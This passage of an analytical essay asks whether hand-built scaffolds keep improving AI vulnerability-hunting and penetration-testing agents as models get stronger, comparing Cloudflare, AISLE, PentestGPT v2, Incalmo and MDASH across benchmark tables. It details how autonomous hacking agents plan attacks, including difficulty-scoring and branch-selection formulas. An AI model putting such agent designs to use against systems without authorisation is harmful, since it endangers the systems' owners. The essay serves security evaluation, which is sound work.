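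A few weeks later, *Build your own vulnerability harness*, by Jones, Godoi and Bourzikas, reported that Cloudflare had expanded the system to 128 repositories. The system had flagged 20,799 possible flaws, of which 12,057 survived validation. Another scaffold's findings brought the total to 13,841. After removing duplicates and findings that were misfiled or posed little risk, Cloudflare had 7,245 left for its engineers to act on.

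At this scale, some of the work has little to do with how capable the model is. Comparing every pair among 13,841 findings would take about 96 million comparisons, so ordinary code first picks out likely duplicates and an agent examines only those. The system also saves every result in a database so that a crash five hours into a run doesn't destroy all the work, and a better model would still need that storage.

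Jones and colleagues therefore call the scaffold "the bit that lasts". But two details in their own account point the other way.

The engineers gave the hunting agents access to Semgrep, a static analyser that searches code for dangerous patterns without running it. In a month of runs, the agents never called it, preferring to read the code and run it. They made heavy use of a much simpler tool, a wish list where they could ask for things they lacked, such as a virtual machine with a particular operating system. The security experts had guessed wrong about what the agents needed, as the Ptaceks' narrator had. But Kim still wants conventional analysis in MDASH because it can map how the parts of a program call each other far more cheaply than a model can.

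The system began as a prompt of about 450 lines that ran an entire audit in a single session. The prompt's phases correspond almost one-to-one to the later stages, and Jones and colleagues say that turning them into separate agents was mostly mechanical. They also say the real value is in the prompts, which still contain the original attack scenarios and bug classes nearly unchanged. Any generic agent can read a prompt of that length, so part of what looks like an elaborate scaffold may be written instructions supported by a good queue and a database.

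A single run of the original prompt found only about half of the bugs that several runs found together, and tended to find the simpler ones. That is a reason to run it many times, which takes much less engineering than the full system.

Cloudflare's criticism of generic agents is a criticism of using one session for a whole repository. Anthropic's script avoids much of this problem by starting a fresh Claude Code agent on each file. The important comparison is between Cloudflare's eight stages and a script like that, preferably one that also uses the 450-line prompt. Cloudflare has not published such a comparison, but it has released the prompt, so others could attempt one.

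Cloudflare's engineers clearly think the model matters. When they compared models inside their scaffold, other models found a fair number of the same bugs as Mythos Preview but usually stopped before combining several small flaws into one serious attack. The engineers also used Mythos Preview to improve the scaffold itself.

Model developers also use scaffolds. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a pipeline with separate agents for scouting and analysis, followed by stages that validate each flaw, assess whether it is exploitable and write a patch. One run on the Linux kernel with OpenAI's cyber model validated 948 vulnerabilities that could give a local user greater privileges, for $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 each. OpenAI has less reason than a scaffold vendor to exaggerate the value of the software around its model, so its use of a staged pipeline suggests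 that such pipelines are still worth building for very strong models, at least for a target this large.

### Small models and the missing haystack

AISLE, a start-up that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, makes the boldest version of the claim. Days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that a company's lasting advantage in AI security is "the system, not the model".

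Fort took vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, cut out the relevant code, and gave it to small, cheap models. Each model got a single request and no tools. All eight recognised the flaw in FreeBSD, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. A subtler flaw in OpenBSD was much harder for them. GPT-OSS-120b fully explained it and another model partly did, but a third classified the code as robust.

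An obvious objection is that Fort did the hardest part for the small models. They received the vulnerable function, often with a hint about what to consider, while Mythos Preview had to find the flaw in a huge codebase. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the small models' task to telling a needle from a single straw, with no haystack. Fort acknowledges the limitation but replies that a good scaffold would narrow the search in the same way.

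However, a scaffold can't identify the vulnerable function in advance. It can show the model every function in turn, but then the model must also recognise sound code. When Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each, they wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs. If one function in a thousand were flawed, and a model flagged every flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones, only about one report in 670 would be right. The false alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower, since a repaired function looks almost identical to the broken one, but a weak model's reports would still need a lot of checking.

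Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much the narrowing matters. The company, which makes the analyser that Cloudflare's agents ignored, tested five models eight times each, first with the whole file and then with only the vulnerable function. For the FreeBSD flaw, four of the models named the right function as their main finding this often:

| Model | Whole file | Function alone |
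|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The fifth, DeepSeek R1, did poorly both times. None of the models gave a complete explanation by Semgrep's strictest standard, even when shown only the function. Semgrep presents the results as a rebuttal of AISLE, and they show that Fort's first test was far easier than the real task. But they also support part of Fort's argument, because if showing a model less code can take it from zero to eight out of eight, a scaffold that divides the code well could be very valuable.

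Fort answered the objection by scanning everything. *System Over Model* describes nano-analyzer, a single Python file of about 1,700 lines. It prompts a cheap model to describe a source file's inputs and weak points, then prompts it again to look for bugs. The model then tries to reject each finding over several rounds of review, and it can search the rest of the code for evidence. Fort ran this on about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. That scan, a similar one of OpenBSD, and all the benchmark runs cost less than $100 in total.

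Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. Fort examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants and found several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the FreeBSD security team began investigating another that had been in the code for about 26 years. So small models can find new flaws without being told which function to examine. But the final selection depended on human review and probably on stronger models. Fort also says the scanner would miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE's full product has found.

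GPT-OSS-20b had wrongly flagged the repaired FreeBSD function in all three earlier runs, but inside the nano-analyzer scanner it correctly cleared the function all three times. It still found the original flaw in two of three runs. The sample is tiny, and the model was now given the whole file, but the result suggests that repeated checking can make up for some of a weak model's poor judgement.

In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security researcher clearbluejar independently ran nano-analyzer on about 50 FreeBSD files with two models small enough for a home computer. Neither run reported the famous flaw. One of the models, Gemma, had hallucinated a safety check in the code. But when clearbluejar repeated the scan of the affected file 17 times, Gemma found the flaw every time.

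False alarms were harder to fix. Gemma's first run reported 30 vulnerabilities, of which only one was a real defect. Clearbluejar then added a stage in which the same model traced each finding back to see whether an attacker could control the relevant input. This cut the 30 reports to five. In a separate test, the new stage kept the famous flaw in all five runs.

This is one of the few real ablations in the debate, since only one part of the scaffold changed. It is good evidence that a scaffold can help a small model produce a list short enough for someone to read, but it doesn't show whether a frontier model would need the extra stage.

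AISLE has since made larger claims. Fort reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the company found 20 of the 23 vulnerabilities disclosed in three consecutive releases of the encryption library OpenSSL. In the last release, AISLE received credit for five and Anthropic for one. On FreeBSD, each received credit for three. These are real discoveries in heavily tested software, but the counts don't show how much effort each company put in or how many findings it had yet to disclose. When Carlini and colleagues described Mythos Preview in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found.

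Fort limits the claim to finding flaws and accepts that Mythos Preview may be much better at exploiting them. In the first test, Fort told the small models about a size limit that Mythos Preview had overcome in its FreeBSD exploit. None of them came up with Mythos Preview's solution, though several suggested untested alternatives.

### Surviving a model change and adding as much as before

Nearly everyone making this case has a commercial interest in it. AISLE's business depends on this view. Microsoft is offering MDASH to customers, including selected US government agencies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud*), and clearbluejar teaches a course on building such pipelines. Cloudflare's interest is less direct, since its main business is protecting websites and it gave its prompt away. These interests don't make the results false, but they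 may help explain why so few of these companies have published a matched run of a generic agent, because such a run could make their product look unnecessary.

The evidence that scaffolds help today is fairly good. Clearbluejar's added stage and Semgrep's narrower inputs both made a large difference with the model held fixed, and MDASH's CyberGym score is hard to explain without some contribution from the scaffold. It is much less clear how much scaffolds help the strongest models.

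The evidence that the advantage won't shrink is weak. Microsoft's main argument is that MDASH benefits from each improvement in models, and Microsoft has changed the models MDASH uses, even adding a security model of its own. But this only shows that S(m, specialised) rises. If a new model raised MDASH from 88% to 95% and a generic agent from 67% to 90%, MDASH would have benefited as Microsoft promises, but its advantage would have fallen from 21 points to five. The odds ratio would also have fallen, from about 3.6 to 2.1, so the smaller gap would not be just a ceiling effect.

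A deeper problem with AISLE's argument is that if a good scaffold can partly substitute for a strong model, as Fort shows, then a stronger model should also partly substitute for the scaffold. The scaffold would then become less useful as models improve, which is what people who expect erosion predict. To show that the advantage lasts, AISLE would need evidence that scaffolds and models are what economists call complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more useful. For example, it could show that its scaffold adds at least as much to Mythos Preview as to GPT-5.4-nano.

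Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare's tracing between repositories might complement a model like this, because every additional flaw the model finds in shared code gives it more to trace. MDASH's hundred specialised auditors look more like substitutes for a better model, since they are meant to find what a general model overlooks.

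Even if its advantage shrinks, a scaffold that works with any model is still useful because models can become unavailable. Fort writes that a US government directive suspended access to Mythos for people who were not US nationals. A company whose scaffold could switch to another model could have kept scanning, though a simple script that can call several models offers much of the same protection.

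## The view that only some parts of a scaffold lose their value

In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), Deng, Liu and colleagues argue that better models make redundant only the parts of a scaffold that compensate for current models' weaknesses. They expect the parts that deal with difficulties inherent in hacking to stay useful however good the model gets.

### Temporary and lasting limits

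The paper counts transcript summarisation, a main feature of the original PentestGPT, whose development Gelei Deng led, among the temporary parts. PentestGPT summarised its own transcript because the models of 2023 could take in little text, while newer ones accept a million tokens. Other temporary parts include separate agents for scouting and attacking, which helped models that could not follow long instructions, and libraries of tool documentation, which helped models that did not know the tools.

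The difficulties that the paper expects to last involve managing a long attack. An agent has to plan over ten or more steps and decide when to stop exploring and start attacking. It has to store its discoveries outside the transcript, which becomes less reliable as it fills up. It also has to judge whether a path is worth pursuing. Deng and colleagues say these problems come from the structure of the task, so a more powerful model will still face them.

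If only some parts of a scaffold lose their value, the Ptaceks could be right that hand-written security knowledge is becoming unnecessary, and Cloudflare could also be right that its stored state will outlast any model.

The distinction between the two lists is unclear, though. Summarising a transcript and storing discoveries outside it are both used because models lose track of long transcripts, yet the first is classed as a temporary fix and the second as a lasting one.

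### Why 200 attempts failed

The researchers read the records of 200 failed runs, 40 from each of five older hacking scaffolds, to find out what goes wrong. Two of them classified the failures independently and then settled their disagreements by discussion. The paper does not report how often they agreed before the discussion.

A run counted as a tool failure ("Type A") if the agent had the right idea but carried it out badly, for example with a malformed command. It counted as a planning failure ("Type B") if the agent had already used its tools successfully but then lost track of what to do next.

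| What went wrong | Kind of failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool or wrong command syntax | Tool | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | Tool | 16% |
| Forgot earlier discoveries | Planning | 18% |
| Committed too early to one path | Planning | 16% |
| Explored too much or too little before attacking | Planning | 12% |
| Completed single steps but could not link them | Planning | 12% |

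Tool failures made up 42% of the total and planning failures 58%, but the mix changed with the length of the attack. On the XBOW challenges, which typically take one to three steps, 68% were tool failures. On GOAD, where an attack takes five to ten steps across several machines, 79% were planning failures. The overall 58% therefore depends heavily on how many runs came from each benchmark.

Two benchmarks provide some independent support for the diagnosis. According to He and colleagues, CVE-Bench identified too little exploration as the main cause of 55–80% of failed runs. PentestEval scored agents separately on each stage of an attack and found them weakest at choosing what to attack and at writing exploits.

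It is less clear that better tools would fix the tool failures. To test this, Deng and colleagues gave PentestGPT the documentation it lacked, and its XBOW score rose from 27% to 38%. Documentation is only one kind of tool improvement, but if better tools could fix 68% of the failures, as the classification suggests, the score could have reached about 77%.

The paper also attributes planning failures to a cause that is "largely invariant to the underlying LLM". Testing that would require a count of planning failures for each model, which the paper does not give. A rising share of planning failures would not be enough to support the claim. If a new model removed most tool failures and half of the planning failures, planning would account for a larger share of the remaining failures even though the model had become much better at planning.

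### How PentestGPT v2 steers its search

Deng and colleagues trace all the planning failures to agents' inability to tell roughly how many more steps a path needs. They built PentestGPT v2 to estimate this as it works.

The new scaffold uses a single agent and keeps a tree of the attack outside the transcript. The root is the target, and the branches hold facts, untested ideas and completed actions. For each branch, the scaffold calculates a difficulty index D from four measures, each between 0 and 1:

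D = 0.3 H + 0.3 (1 − E) + 0.2 C + 0.2 (1 − S)

- H is the estimated number of steps left. The model's guesses were off by 4.2 steps on average but ranked the branches fairly well, so the scaffold uses only how a branch compares with the others. The longest gets 1 and the shortest gets 0.
- E is the strength of the evidence, averaged along the branch. A working login scores 1.0, a confirmed flaw with a known exploit 0.8, a plausible idea 0.5 and a guess 0.3.
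- C is the share of the context window already in use.
- S is the success rate of earlier attempts on the branch.

Suppose a branch has H = 0.5, E = 0.475, C = 0.2 and S = 0.5. Its difficulty is 0.15 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.10, or about 0.45. Below 0.3 the agent would attack, and above 0.6 it would gather more information. Between those thresholds, as here, the model receives the four measures and chooses what to do. If several failed attempts then lowered S to 0.2 and raised H to 1, the difficulty would reach 0.66 and the agent would go back to gathering information.

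The scaffold also has to choose which branch to work on next. It picks the one with the highest value of

P + √2 · √(ln N / n) − 0.5 D

where P is how promising the branch looks, N is the number of actions so far and n is the number spent on this branch. The middle term favours branches that the agent has neglected. After each action, the scaffold sets P to 70% of its old value plus 30% of a score for the result, which is 1 for success, 0.5 for partial success and 0.1 for failure. A branch with P = 0.6 drops to 0.45 after one failure.

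The scaffold abandons the branch when D stays above 0.8 after three attempts, but may reopen it if the agent later finds a password that could help.

With these weights, D cannot exceed 0.8 until the context window is at least 45% full, because the other three measures add up to at most 0.71. A model with a larger window would take longer to abandon the same hopeless branch, so the index's measure of task difficulty depends partly on the model.

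PentestGPT v2 has two other main parts. One provides a library of general attack techniques, without solutions to benchmark challenges, and standard interfaces to 38 security tools. The other is a database of the machines, passwords and vulnerabilities that the agent has found. Before each step, the scaffold gives the model only the entries relevant to the current branch. It also starts to compress the transcript when the context window is 40% full.

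The 40% limit comes from a test of three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They followed instructions correctly 94% of the time when the context window was 40% full, 78% when it was 60% full and 61% when it was 80% full. A newer model may well follow instructions reliably with a much fuller window.

### Scores and ablations

PentestGPT v2 with Claude Opus 4.5 solved 91% of the XBOW challenges in its best of three runs and 89% on average, while the best older scaffold solved 61%. PentestGPT v2 also took over 12 of the 13 practice machines in the original PentestGPT benchmark and four of the five GOAD hosts. The best older scaffold took over nine of the machines and two of the hosts.

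In a live competition on the training platform Hack The Box, it solved 10 of 13 new machines and ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 participants. No other scaffold ran there with the same model, so this result provides little evidence of how much the design contributed.

The ablation is more informative. Using GPT-5.2 throughout, Deng and colleagues started with a raw shell and added one part at a time:

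| Configuration | XBOW | Practice machines (of 13) | GOAD hosts (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw shell | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| Plus tools and knowledge | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| Plus difficulty-guided search | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| Plus memory (full PentestGPT v2) | 85% | 12 | 4 |
| Best older scaffold, same model | 61% | 9 | 2 |

The raw shell did about as well as the older scaffolds. It beat two of the four on XBOW and tied with the best on GOAD. That fits the claim that much of the older engineering had lost its value by late 2025.

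The GOAD results also fit the theory, because planning and memory helped but better tools made no difference. However, each gain was a single host, and all the tests ran on one small network.

The XBOW results fit this view less well. The attacks are short and most failures were supposed to be tool failures, yet search and memory together added 17 points, while tools added 14. Memory alone added eight, although the median challenge took only 12 calls to the model, so the agent had little time to forget anything. The tools and knowledge are also the sort of help that better models should make redundant, according to the paper, but they still improved GPT-5.2 considerably.

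The ablation can't show whether the difficulty estimates help, because it adds them at the same time as the tree search. In a test that comes closer to separating the two, removing the difficulty penalty from the formula for choosing branches lowered the share of completed subtasks from 73.8% to 68.4%. That test used the 30 tuning runs, all with GPT-4o. The paper's introduction also reports that difficulty assessment cut the rate of planning failures from 58% to 27%, but the paper describes no experiment that produced these figures.

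The four baselines were all older hacking scaffolds (the original PentestGPT, AutoPT, PentestAgent and VulnBot), not generic coding agents. The nearest substitute for a generic agent is the raw shell, which the scaffold beat by 31 points on XBOW. That gap probably overstates the scaffold's advantage over a good generic agent, because the raw shell dropped the oldest text when its transcript got too long. Claude Code summarises old text and can write notes to a file, so a memory component would have less to add.

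A generic coding agent would probably have been a stronger baseline than the older scaffolds. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* that unmodified Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 substantially outperformed all earlier penetration-testing systems.

### Does the limit belong to the task or the model?

Deng and colleagues are surely right that the task demands memory and planning, since anyone who breaks into a network has to remember which passwords they have found and decide when to give up on an attack that isn't working. But a scaffold doesn't necessarily have to supply them. The paper says that human testers judge difficulty by intuition built from experience, which seems like something a model could learn in training.

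Researchers could test whether a limitation comes from the model by keeping a generic agent unchanged, giving it successively better models, and counting planning failures on attacks of the same length. If the failures disappear, the limitation came from the model. They could test whether a planning component has lasting value by adding it to each of those models and checking whether it still helps on tasks hard enough to leave room for improvement.

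Some needs come from the task itself. If a run produces more text than the model can take in, something outside the context window must store the rest. This is a reason to expect external storage to remain useful, but not necessarily a specialised database, because a generic agent with file access can already save the text to files.

The paper's best evidence for a lasting advantage comes from running each model with and without "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before acting. Thinking raised nearly every score. Turning it on left PentestGPT v2's lead over PentestAgent on XBOW at 24 points with GPT-5.2, increased it from 27 to 31 with Opus 4.5, and reduced it from 30 to 25 with Gemini 3 Pro. So longer reasoning did not generally replace the scaffold. However, all three models belong to roughly the same generation, and the comparison is again with an older scaffold.

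Other evidence suggests that the model can take over planning from the scaffold. A survey by He, Deng and colleagues describes a recent shift to training hacking agents by reinforcement learning, with rewards for results that a program can check, such as a captured flag. One project, Pen-Strategist, trained a model's attack strategy this way and raised task completion by 47.5% on average. The survey still lists multi-stage attacks as an open problem, which suggests that training has not yet solved planning.

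Small improvements in reliability also make a large difference in long attacks. If an agent completes each step with probability p, independently and without retries, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 90% per step, it finishes a ten-step attack about 35% of the time and a 32-step attack about 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes them about 90% and 72% of the time. A model that makes fewer mistakes may therefore be able to complete a long attack that seemed impossible without a special planner.

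Results on GOAD also suggest that an agent can manage without a difficulty index. Happe and Cito's Cochise, whose planner has no such index, took over all three domains in three of five runs with Gemini 3 Flash. Deng and colleagues had compromised only two of five hosts using Cochise with the same model. The version or starting position may have differed, but such a large gap is a reason to be careful with baselines that weren't set up by the agent's own developers.

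### Longer attacks in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the length of cyber tasks by how long they take human experts. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of task models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The token limit was the same throughout, so bigger token budgets don't explain the growth. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted.

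AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise, compared with five to ten on GOAD. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the agent used in the original evaluation as a standard loop of reasoning and acting, with security tools and a way to compress long transcripts. If Mythos Preview ran in much the same agent, it completed the 32 steps with only basic help with memory and no difficulty-guided search.

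The Last Ones was weakly defended and had a planted route, but AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, which took five months to build, has stronger defences and no such route. The goal is to gain administrative control of a company's research domain. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. All three probably used the same scaffold. If so, the difference in results came from the models.

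In February, Deng and colleagues also predicted that better tools, more documentation and better prompts could not overcome three barriers: attacks that require real invention, defenders who set traps, and campaigns that last for weeks. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models devised new techniques on Zero Energy. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. This looks a lot like invention, and it happened less than a year after the prediction.

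The other two barriers remain largely untested. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. The median successful run was long, at 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, but it did not last weeks. A misconfigured router also let the model reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so the attack was shorter than AISI intended. AISI adds that better scaffolding could still improve the results, although a model that always succeeds on this range could only become faster or cheaper.

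Harder targets leave more room for a scaffold to help. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at the easy, medium and hard levels, but most medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any at the top "elite" level. Those unsolved challenges would be a good test of whether a planning component still helps.

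The planner's rule for abandoning difficult branches might even hold back a stronger model. The one practice machine that PentestGPT v2 failed to solve used a custom protocol with no public documentation. The agent correctly identified the service, but after three failed attempts the difficulty index was so high that the scaffold abandoned the branch. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the index cannot distinguish difficult problems that known methods can solve from problems that need a new idea, because it rates both as very difficult. Giving up saved time if the model could not have solved the problem anyway, but a model that can spend hours experimenting with an unfamiliar system might have succeeded if the scaffold had let it continue. Running PentestGPT v2 on such targets with GPT-6.2 Astra, with and without the rule, would show whether the rule has already become a handicap.

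## Whether the advantage shrinks from one model generation to the next

To test whether the advantage shrinks, researchers have to keep the scaffolds the same and change only the model. Deng and colleagues did this before they built PentestGPT v2, running four models in five older hacking scaffolds. They concluded that the scaffolds' designs matter less as models improve.

### Five scaffolds, four models

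The table gives each scaffold's score on the XBOW challenges, taking the best of three runs:

| Scaffold | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 27% | 36% | 39% | 42% |
| AutoPT | 28% | 35% | 37% | 40% |
| PentestAgent | 34% | 42% | 46% | 49% |
| VulnBot | 39% | 44% | 46% | 45% |
| Cochise | 34% | 39% | 39% | 43% |
| Highest minus lowest, in points | 12 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
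| Odds ratio, highest to lowest | 1.73 | 1.46 | 1.45 | 1.44 |

According to the paper's introduction, the gaps between scaffolds shrank "by over half" from GPT-4o to GPT-5. That figure comes from dividing the gap by the lowest score, which gives 44% for GPT-4o (12 points divided by 27) and 22.5% for GPT-5 (9 divided by 40), a fall of just under half. Most of that fall comes from the higher scores, since a gap of 12 points would have been only 30% of GPT-5's lowest score.

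The gap shrank by only a quarter in percentage points. The odds ratio also fell, so there may be some convergence that the change of scale doesn't explain. But three points on XBOW is about three challenges, and scores in the paper's later tests varied by two or three points between runs.

The ranking of the scaffolds also changed. VulnBot led with GPT-4o but gained only six points from the switch to GPT-5, while PentestAgent gained 15 and overtook it. PentestAgent's lead over AutoPT grew from six points to nine. The gap narrowed between some pairs of scaffolds and widened between others.

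The gap between the best and worst scaffolds stopped shrinking with newer models. Deng and colleagues reran every scaffold except Cochise with GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each with and without extended reasoning, and found gaps of 8 to 11 percentage points. With GPT-5.2 in reasoning mode, scores ranged from 50% to 61%, an odds ratio of 1.56, higher than with GPT-5.

PentestAgent came first in all six of these settings, and also with GPT-5, followed each time by VulnBot, PentestGPT and AutoPT. If the scaffolds differed only by chance, their order would probably have changed at least once. Some difference between the designs therefore seems to persist when the model changes, though only about ten points separate the best scaffold from the worst.

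Deng and colleagues also report convergence on the 13 practice machines of the PentestGPT benchmark. They say the gap between scaffolds fell from two machines with GPT-4o to one with GPT-5, when the scaffolds took over seven or eight machines each. That range leaves out Cochise, which took over only four. With Cochise included, the gap grew from two machines to four. It may be reasonable to leave Cochise out, since its designers built it for Windows networks and it took over four machines with every model, but even then the gap shrank by only one machine. On GOAD, a Windows network, Cochise stayed one host ahead of its nearest rival with all four models.

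The bigger problem is that the table contains no generic agent. All five scaffolds are specialised, so the gaps between them are not values of A(m). The paper's only generic baseline is the raw shell, which did about as well as the older scaffolds with GPT-5.2, but nobody ran it with GPT-4o. If it had scored 10% with GPT-4o, the older scaffolds would have had an advantage of 17 to 29 points and since lost nearly all of it, but if it had scored 30%, their advantage would have been small to begin with.

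### Incalmo before and after Sonnet 4.5

Incalmo is a better case because its developers also ran the same models without it. The toolkit turns the model's high-level instructions into commands and keeps track of the network, the possible routes through it and the machines the attacker controls.

Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University tested the toolkit in 2025 with six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. With the toolkit, the models fully compromised five of the networks and partly compromised four more. Without it, none completed a multi-stage attack on any network, and their best result was one stolen file.

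*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 40 networks. A network counted as a success if the agent obtained at least one critical asset, such as a sensitive database. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 networks with Incalmo and on three with a plain shell. That makes A(m) about 85 percentage points, far more than in any other matched comparison of hacking agents so far. An expert at a leading model developer had helped write the shell agent's prompt, so it was not a neglected baseline.

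Singer and colleagues also tried two other specialised scaffolds, PentestGPT and CAI, on ten of the networks, and both largely failed. The shell agents wasted effort on irrelevant tasks and got commands wrong. Depending on the model, they correctly carried out only 1% to 30% of the steps the attacks required. Incalmo took over that work from the model, and with it even the small Claude Haiku 3.5 succeeded on most networks.

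Some of the 85 points probably come from how well the toolkit suited the test. Anthropic acknowledges that the researchers built some of Incalmo's tools with these scenarios in mind, and that real networks would require new tools. The test networks also had no active defenders, and the attacks relied on known flaws.

In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a newer model, Sonnet 4.5, had stolen the data from a test network without the toolkit. The network imitated the one that attackers broke into at the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Sonnet 3.5, with only a shell and standard security tools, had never found the target machines and gave up after concluding that its environment was too restricted. Sonnet 4.5 identified the software on the target and recalled the publicly known flaw behind the original breach before stealing the data.

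In *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that current models can attack networks of this size without "the custom tools needed by previous generations". But Anthropic cautions that Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five trials on the Equifax network, and that without the toolkit it could not make meaningful progress on five of the nine networks tested.

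The advantage has almost certainly shrunk on the Equifax network. If Incalmo never failed there, its advantage would have dropped from 100 percentage points with Sonnet 3.5 to 60 with Sonnet 4.5. But these figures are very uncertain, because two successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

There is no sign that the advantage shrank on the five networks where Sonnet 4.5 made no measurable progress without Incalmo. But a floor effect could hide a decline, because a model may get much better at the early steps and score no higher if it still fails at a later one. Anthropic has not published scores for Sonnet 4.5 with Incalmo, so nobody can calculate A(m) for that model on any of the nine networks.

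The one clear improvement came on a network modelled on a famous breach, with a flaw that people had written about for years. The Ptaceks' argument would predict this, since a model that has read about a flaw no longer needs a toolkit to supply that knowledge.

The comparison is some evidence against Deng and colleagues' expectation that planning will remain difficult after the problems with tools are solved. Once Incalmo handled the technical steps, Sonnet 3.5 planned well enough to empty all 48 databases on the Equifax network. Anthropic concludes that the model could already reason strategically but lacked the technical knowledge. However, Incalmo's record of machines and routes must have made the planning easier.

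### An advantage that rises before it falls

A scaffold's advantage may not shrink steadily as models improve. In *Beyond the Model*, the gap between a fuller coding scaffold and a minimal one narrowed as Qwen models improved but showed no steady trend across DeepSeek models. The paper suggests a threshold effect, in which weak models can't use a complicated scaffold, middling models gain a lot from it, and strong models solve many of the tasks without it. A study that compared only weak and middling models would then find a growing advantage, and one that compared only middling and strong models would find a shrinking one.

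Incalmo was useful even without a strong model, probably because it simplifies the model's job. A scaffold with many roles, tools and formats gives the model more to keep track of, so how strong a model must be to benefit from a scaffold may depend on how much it has to manage.

Large gaps between scaffolds can also persist with good models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites tests on a small version of SWE-bench Verified that compared SWE-Agent, a coding scaffold, with HAL Generalist, an all-purpose one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent and 34% in HAL Generalist, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. The gap was 34 points for both models, although Sonnet 4.5 was stronger on these tasks in either scaffold. The odds ratio was lower for Sonnet 4.5 (4.1) than for GPT-5 (6.2), so here too, whether the stronger model gains less from the scaffold depends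 on whether the gap is measured in points or odds.

A gap that large may be due more to HAL Generalist than to SWE-Agent. Both sets of results come from software engineering, where the scaffolds don't have to map a network or keep track of stolen passwords, so the results are at most weak evidence about hacking.

### CyberGym from 18% to over 90%

CyberGym has the longest series of scores for both models and hand-built systems. When the benchmark appeared in June 2025, the best single model, Claude Sonnet 4, reproduced 17.9% of its vulnerabilities, according to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*. The model ran in OpenHands, a general coding agent, with extended reasoning switched off.

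The security company depthfirst then built its own system. Its *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* reports that the system scored about 53%, compared with about 28% in earlier evaluations of current models. It attributes the difference to the environment, infrastructure and architecture around the model, and argues that naive prompting leaves much of a model's ability unused.

Soon afterwards, Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and reported a score of 50%, so a new model had nearly matched what depthfirst had gained through engineering. depthfirst wrote in an update to its post that the result strengthened its argument, but the result fits the opposite view at least as well. Running depthfirst's system with Opus 4.5 would settle the matter. The advantage would have survived the new model if the system scored 75%, but would be mostly gone if it scored 55%.

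Scores kept rising in 2026. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists GPT-5.5 at 81.8% and Opus 4.8 at 78.8%. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* gives 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's model for security work. Alongside the results for MDASH, Microsoft's system of more than 100 agents, the series looks like this:

| Period | Models as their developers or the benchmark's creators ran them | Built systems |
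|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4: 17.9% | |
| Late 2025 | Earlier evaluations: about 28%; Opus 4.5: 50% | depthfirst: about 53% |
| Early 2026 | Opus 4.6: 66.6% | |
| April and May 2026 | Mythos Preview: 83.1%; GPT-5.5: 81.8% | MDASH: 88.45% |
| Later in 2026 | Opus 4.8: 78.8%; Mythos 5: 83.8%; GPT-5.5-Cyber: 85.6% | MDASH: 91.0% or 96.5% |

The lower of MDASH's two later figures was probably scored under the benchmark's normal rule. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, that rule requires the agent's input to crash the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired one.

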